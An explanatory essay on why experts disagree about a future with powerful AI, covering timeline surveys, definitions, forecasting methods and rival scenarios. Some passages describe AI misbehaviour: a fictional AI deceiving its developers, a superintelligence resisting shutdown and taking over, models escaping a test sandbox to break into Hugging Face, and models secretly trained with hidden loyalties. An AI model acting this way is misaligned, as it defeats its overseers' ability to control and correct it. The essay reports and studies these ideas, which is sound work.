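# What a future with powerful AI will look like: why experts disagree, and how to reason when little confidence is justified

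## What are experts being asked when they are asked about the future of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do work people do with their minds, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other companies aim to build powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most cognitive work. Researchers who have thought hard about what would follow disagree enormously. Some expect an ordinary technology that spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Others expect human extinction, or a civilisation unlike anything in history. Some of this disagreement is about what will happen, but some arises because people are answering different questions when they talk about "the future of AI".

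AI has improved quickly in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the best figure rose from an hour and a half in April to three hours and six minutes in May. By December the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also helps to build AI. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. But models are not consistently reliable, and still fail one time in five at the task lengths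 that METR reports.

### Four questions under one name

Experts are asked when powerful AI will arrive. A person's *timeline* is their answer, given as probabilities over the possible dates. The question is about what machines can do, so a system that exists only inside the company that built it would count.

Experts are also asked how fast the world will change once AI reaches a given capability. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: a capability exists, then businesses build it into products and workflows, then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first took up electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts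 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the American economy and examined why the experts disagreed. Their disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve.

Experts even define "fast" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of *takeoff* by the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes or days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead measured it by economic output. He called takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year,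 so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything economists have studied in a large economy.

One question is whether elected governments, a few people who control the AI systems, or the systems themselves will hold power once powerful AI arrives. Forecasts of arrival dates and growth rates don't answer it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reports panellists' forecasts of how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. (Two are now.) Those forecasts concern the power of some people over others. Whether people will keep control over AI systems is a separate question, and AI safety researchers have mostly worked on that one.

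Whether a future with powerful AI is good depends on the facts and on what a person values. In another LEAP wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the typical expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress, against 85 with slow progress, but expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat worldwide. Someone who cares most about long lives might therefore think much better of that future than someone who cares most about contentment would. Similarly, two people who agree that AI systems will end up running everything while humans live in comfort can still disagree about whether that outcome is good or terrible.

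### What counts as arrival

The usual name for the threshold is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can handle general knowledge. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. People have since defined it in many ways, and some definitions are far harder to meet than others.

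*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the largest survey of AI researchers, which shows how much the choice of question matters. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

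The combined forecast reached a 50% chance that machines could do every task in 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates given for the task and occupation questions differ by 69 years. They point out that before answering the occupation question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Perhaps thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, makes automation feel further away. Anyone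 who quotes only one of these dates as "what AI researchers think" leaves out how much their answers differed between the two questions.

A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second.

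Even careful readers misread survey questions. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models largely drafted and people then checked, explain the 2116 date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question ruled deployment out. They also list an older definition of high-level machine intelligence, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a much lower bar, since machines need only do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person.

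LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour would. AI could meet this definition even if robots could not wire a house, but it would not then meet the one that Grace and colleagues used. LEAP's panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

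Other definitions leave out the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten mental abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. These scores track progress, but you can't tell from them how a model that scored 80% could affect the job market.

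*Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every domain, which is a higher threshold than AGI. Some people expect it within months of AGI and others expect a gap of decades, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for the other.

### What counts as catastrophe

Bostrom's definition, restated in *Existential Risk*, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An *existential catastrophe* is the event itself. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction at the last physically possible moment would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

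*Disempowerment* means a lasting loss of human influence over the future, whether or not people survive. It overlaps with existential catastrophe but is a different concept. Nearly everybody would call it a catastrophe if AI systems whose goals included nothing of value took over by force, even if some humans survived. But if humanity deliberately handed power to AI successors that shared its values, people would be disempowered, yet it is far from obvious that the future would lose its worth.

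Surveys define AI catastrophe in incompatible ways. Grace and colleagues asked for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". LEAP, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about events in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. LEAP's definition includes an AI-assisted plague that kills a billion people, even if humanity fully recovers, but excludes a permanent takeover in which nobody dies. Grace and colleagues' definition does the opposite in both cases. An expert could therefore consistently give a low probability on one question and a high probability on the other.

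### Who the experts are

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and they know in detail how models learn and where they fail. But they are not trained forecasters, and most have not spent much time on the long-run question. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come, and 10.3% about its social impacts. These low figures also suggest that the survey did not mainly attract people with an agenda. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, adds that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

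AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might come to act against human intentions, and how to prevent it. They have usually spent longer thinking about the long run than anyone else in the debate. But people who consider powerful AI distant or harmless have little reason to join the field, so agreement within it is weaker evidence than it looks. Grace and colleagues found that survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Their survey cannot show whether thinking about the risk makes people worried or worried people think about it more.

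Economists know how earlier technologies spread and what held them back. But their evidence comes from economies in which machines did only some of the work, and it is an open question how much of that evidence applies to an economy where machines could do nearly all the work.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They are good at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, but that record comes from short-run questions with clear answers, and they mostly lack technical knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or technical knowledge should count for more in forecasts about AI.

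Staff at AI laboratories see models before release and know how much of the laboratory's own research AI already does, something outsiders have to guess. Their salaries, shares and reputations also depend on the answer. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compared relying on AI builders for these forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since in both cases the companies have only part of the relevant knowledge.

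The groups overlap, since many safety researchers work at laboratories. A survey's "experts" can be almost any mixture. LEAP, for example, pools AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

There is no established science of AI's long-run outcome. Karnofsky argued in 2021 that the question draws on AI, neuroscience, growth economics, history and philosophy, and that no job or credential makes a person an expert on all of it. He doubted that the question suits an academic discipline, since it is more like predicting an election than like political science. There are more surveys and better measurements now, but Sarma and colleagues in 2026 describe a field with few independent models, in which no forecast of AGI has yet reached its target date. They suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. Climate scientists who disagree about the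 numbers still share physical laws and a long temperature record.

### How to read the numbers

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Suppose eight researchers each name the year by which they have 50% credence that powerful AI will exist, and they answer 2029, 2032, 2032, 2036, 2044, 2060, 2060 and 2120.

The *median* is the middle of the ordered answers, here 2040, halfway between 2036 and 2044. The *interquartile range* is the span that holds the middle half of the answers, here 2032 to 2060. The ordinary average is later than the median, at about 2052, because one researcher answered 2120. If that researcher had said 2500, the average would rise to 2099 but the median would not change, which is why surveys often report medians. However, the median doesn't show that someone answered 2120, and that person might be right.

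Published figures can describe how much people disagree, as that range does, or how unsure each person is. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median LEAP expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These figures describe a typical expert's uncertainty. The median expert also thinks AGI is 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Someone who held exactly these views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport them.

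*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If one of the eight researchers has made a hundred predictions at 70% and about seventy came true, that researcher is well calibrated at that level. Checking this requires many resolved predictions, and nobody has any about the fate of civilisation. Good calibration on next year's test scores may not carry over to that question.

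## What futures do researchers describe?

Some researchers have gone beyond forecasting a date and described, in essays, books and dated scenarios, how they expect the world to reach powerful AI. They disagree about how quickly AI will change the world, who or what will hold power afterwards, and how good the future would be if humanity survives.

### A technology that spreads over decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world as earlier general-purpose technologies did, slowly and with people in control. They don't use "normal" to mean minor. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

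Their causal story has four stages. First, researchers improve AI models. Second, companies build products on them, such as coding assistants. Third, workers start to use the products and learn what they are good for. Fourth, firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology. They expect this last stage to take decades, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started, even in software engineering. Electricity was slow to raise factory productivity for the same reason. Owners first had to realise that electric power could be sent anywhere in a building, which let them lay out the whole factory around an assembly line.

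Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove these delays, because most causes lie outside the models. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever its inventor is. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on a public road can kill people.

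Their best recent evidence is about reliability. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A business could delegate work to the first agent but not the second, and Narayanan's team found that the benchmarks they examined did not distinguish between them. The team also measured models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also points to jobs that were supposed to disappear, such as radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them.

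The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though, thinks businesses are slow to adopt AI because the models can't yet do the work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that an AI that was really like a human worker would be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's files and messages in minutes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a similar objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If they are right, the delay would mostly vanish once AI was good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from AI that still needs a person beside it, so it doesn't show what would happen with AI that can work alone.

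Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that would count against their view if they proved wrong. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would lead quickly to superintelligence. Two case studies in an August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* offer early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

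*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* doesn't give the picture of 2035 or 2045 that people often ask for. It explains that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted computers. It also says that political choices could lead to radically different futures, so it offers its view partly as advice.

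### Transformation within years

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that trains AI to write software better than its own engineers can. The company uses this AI to speed up its research, and soon AI systems do nearly all of it, with each generation building the next. Superintelligence follows within about a year. The company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, but a Chinese rival is close behind, and the company could lose its lead if it pauses.

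The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and AI systems take over and kill humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds its AI so that people can oversee it, and a small committee ends up controlling the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo and Lifland stressed that they were highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

Kokotajlo and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen have changed their dates several times. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything people can was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.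 The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. They had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, but it has not. AI has also not become more prominent in the public's mind, according to the survey they had chosen to measure this.

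Their favourite evidence is how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. He assumes the gain over unaided work (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

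The starting figure is a judgement, however. A METR study found that AI made engineers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If you start from 1.1 and change nothing else, the date moves to the autumn of 2029. So even a large error in the starting figure shifts the date by only a year and a half, and the forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues.

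The leaders of AI companies describe a similar future but are usually more optimistic about how it will turn out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period when technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Riemer and Peter dispute his claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

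Some people inside AI companies would like to go more slowly. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects change greater than anyone alive has experienced. He thinks slowing down would probably be good if the whole world could coordinate on it. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

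AI could transform the world rapidly even if the transformation starts after 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He agrees with economists that spreading AI through the economy is hard, and gives even odds that it would take ten years or more after AGI arrives for AI to actually be doing half of those jobs. But his median estimate of the time from AGI to AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is only four years. On those numbers, superhuman AI would probably arrive while businesses were still adopting human-level AI, and it could then help them adopt superhuman AI.

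This scenario depends on AI research speeding up once AI does it, and Alexander calls that one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so a company with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips. If AI takes over the coding at the leading laboratories and their progress barely speeds up, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about its most important step.

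Their latest scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means, including slower research, more openness from the laboratories and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. The team now assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a date of 2028 is their estimate of what is technically feasible.

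### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for short-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then set out eleven points of agreement. It defines *strong AGI* as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

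Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this would mean their view had failed. Both groups expect AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

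They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI has already exceeded that last forecast in mathematics, where it solved famous open problems in 2026 with little human help.

On policy, they agree that *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, is unsolved, and that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand the industry and watch for any company secretly using AI to improve its own AI very fast.

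Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what comes after the next few years. Kokotajlo's group thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They also expect monitoring, restricted access and similar controls to help keep AI manageable, whereas Kokotajlo's group expects such controls to fail against superhuman systems. Kokotajlo's group therefore asks for a ten-year delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, prefer to make society more resilient.

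### Doubts about present methods

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if technical progress were very fast. Other researchers doubt that today's methods can produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text won't reach human-level intelligence, because it would lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He thinks AI will have to learn from video and other sensory data, as animals do.

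Narayanan has similar doubts. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs, but they have no such check for creativity. He also thinks people improve their concepts while working on a problem, which is why sleeping on it helps, and that current models can't do this. He offers these as hypotheses that still need testing. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a related doubt about AI improving itself: AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose what to improve and have to check the results.

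In July, Narayanan allowed for a few exceptions in narrow domains, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematics has since become a much bigger exception. Doubters can reply that the theory would predict success there, because a computer can check a proof. Better evidence against them would be an AI that learned a job over several months, as a new employee does, or that chose research questions specialists later found worth asking.

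Doubts about language models matter more for forecasts of the next ten years than for forecasts of the rest of the century. LeCun, for example, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but through methods other than language models.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody on Earth. They don't claim to know when somebody will build one.

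Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with passing on genes, such as sweet food and sex, and then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to want things that went along with high scores in training but that have very different results once it has more options.

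Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and nobody interfering. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take resources that people need, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. By definition, it would also be better than people at planning how to do these things. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

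Today's models provide some support for the argument that AI could take over. According to Riemer and Peter, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that capable models can pursue a task well past the limits their developers set. It doesn't show that they have lasting goals of their own, which the argument depends on.

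Alexander accepts much of this reasoning but is far from certain of it. Current language models seem friendlier than earlier theorists expected. Researchers have also found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general. Alexander finds this hopeful because it suggests that models have a general notion of "good" that training could strengthen as a whole. AI might also help solve alignment before it becomes powerful enough to take over.

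He considers the first AI systems that humanity would have no plausible chance of stopping. He estimates a 20% chance that those systems would want to eliminate people, given the safety work companies do now. He would put the chance at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

Good behaviour by today's models doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect the trouble to come when an AI is strong enough to win. Their case would be much weaker if researchers could read a model's goals directly and show that the goals stayed the same as the model became far more capable.

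### Losing power to institutions or to a few people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. People who have lost economic power find it harder to defend their political power, so each loss makes the next more likely.

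Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes often give their citizens less say. But people still run those governments, so the comparison can't show what would happen if AI did the governing too.

One objection is that people could keep their votes and company shares, and that honest AI advisers could warn them in time. The argument from Kulveit and colleagues holds only if voters and owners keep giving up control anyway because each step benefits them. A society would count against it if it automated most of its work and still made choices its citizens wanted, even when those choices significantly slowed growth. Narayanan shares part of their worry. He said in his keynote that a world where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned. But he thinks laws and politics can prevent it, and he objects to treating it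 as inevitable.

AI could also help a few people take power from everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey, and rulers have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. AI that could replace those soldiers and officials would remove that check.

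Davidson and colleagues describe how a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey one person rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to a particular person or group, and the government could later buy those models. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to a system far better at strategy and hacking than anything its opponents have.

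Alexander finds the corporate version hard to believe. The head of the company would need help from people on the alignment team and from security staff who ought to notice changes to the AI's values, and such conspiracies are rare. The government version scares him more. He adds that a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth would have little reason to be cruel, though that depends on the character of whoever takes power. The danger would be smaller if several rival groups had equally good AI, and if outsiders could reliably test models for hidden loyalties.

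### Survival with most of the value lost

The philosopher William MacAskill asks what happens if humanity avoids all of these disasters. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought, he treats the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future is if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would increase that to 10%. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 50%, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would increase it to 40%.

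MacAskill's figure is as low as 10%, even for a rich and peaceful civilisation, because a very good future may require getting many things right together, such as how people treat digital minds, how they divide up the resources of space and what they think makes a life go well. If the value of the future is the product of five such factors, and a civilisation gets half of the possible value on each, it ends up with about 3% of the total. Past societies kept slaves while thinking well of themselves, and ours keeps billions of animals in factory farms. AI could make such mistakes permanent by enforcing a set of laws or values indefinitely.

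The conclusion depends heavily on how value is calculated. If the five matters add together instead of multiplying, the same civilisation gets half of the total. And if extra good lives matter less once there are already many, an ordinary pleasant future might be close to the best. MacAskill also considers whether people with time to reflect would come to agree on what is good, or could trade so that each group got most of what it wanted. If they did either, much less value would be lost.

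### The positions compared

A person can hold several of these views at once. Alexander expects rapid change and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity. If it doesn't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential, such as a terrible regime or a nuclear war. If that 30% applies to the remaining 80%, the combined probability is 44%.

Most of these writers don't forecast particular years. The last four rows of the table describe what the writers expect if AI has become powerful enough by the date shown.

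| Position | 2035 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI in wide use, people in control, firms and laws still adapting | No forecast, because they think it is too far ahead to foresee |
| Rapid transformation (*AI 2027* authors) | Strong AGI more likely than not, and possibly superintelligence, unless governments slow it down | A radically changed world, which AI or people might control |
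| Present methods fall short (LeCun) | Useful AI, but no AGI from language models alone | Human-level AI by other methods |
| Misaligned takeover (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Everyone dead if anyone has built superintelligence with methods like today's | The same, unless a ban has held or somebody has solved alignment |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | More wealth, with AI making more of the decisions | People have little influence and no way to regain it |
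| Seizure of power (Davidson and colleagues) | A small group may be able to rule without willing soldiers or officials | The same regime may still be in power |
| Most value lost (MacAskill) | People make early choices about AI and space that may be hard to undo | A surviving civilisation far worse than it could have been |

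## What do surveys of experts show?

The writers described so far have unusually detailed views, and surveys can show how common such views are among experts. In the LEAP panel, most experts expect AI to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100. The typical AI researcher sees about a one in twenty chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But experts' answers differ enormously, and a small change in a question can move the typical answer by decades.

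### When experts expect powerful AI

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in October 2023, before ChatGPT was a year old, so their results are now mainly useful as a baseline. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

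Grace and colleagues made the combined forecast by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. They had enough respondents to measure this average quite precisely, but the individual answers were no closer together than in their previous survey.

In the summer of 2022, the average answer to the same question was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and AI has improved far more since then, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what the same people think today.

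Most of these researchers did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly. Assuming machines could do every task, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within two years, and 60% within 30 years. In *AI 2027*, the move from that point to superintelligence takes about a year. But the median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years.

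LEAP, a panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers more recent forecasts. Its members are prominent people whom a policymaker might consult, rather than a random sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of them.

In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives before 2100 at all. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date for an even chance of AGI to the late 2050s. An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the remaining 80%, so the date falls between 2050 and 2065.

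*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports how important the panel expects AI to be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 and no higher, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity. The experts gave levels 9 and 10 the same combined chance.

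The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small given how quickly AI improved over that period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts' recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

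AI safety researchers expect powerful AI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it was actually used to do them.

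Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2033 and the late 2050s. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product that beats 90% of professionals, and most of the panel must agree that such a product exists. On the other hand, the safety leaders' definition covers manual jobs, and several of the leaders said they would have given earlier dates if it didn't. The larger cause is probably that the two surveys reached very different people.

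### How likely they think a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that machines could do every task, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave 5% to the worst outcome. The average was 9% because some respondents gave it much more. About this outcome, 38% gave a probability of at least 10%.

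Of the experts surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, 59% of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's forecasts, from May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. If AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 10%. Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt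 governments to act before a very large one.

The panel thinks a smaller disaster is more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public 35%.

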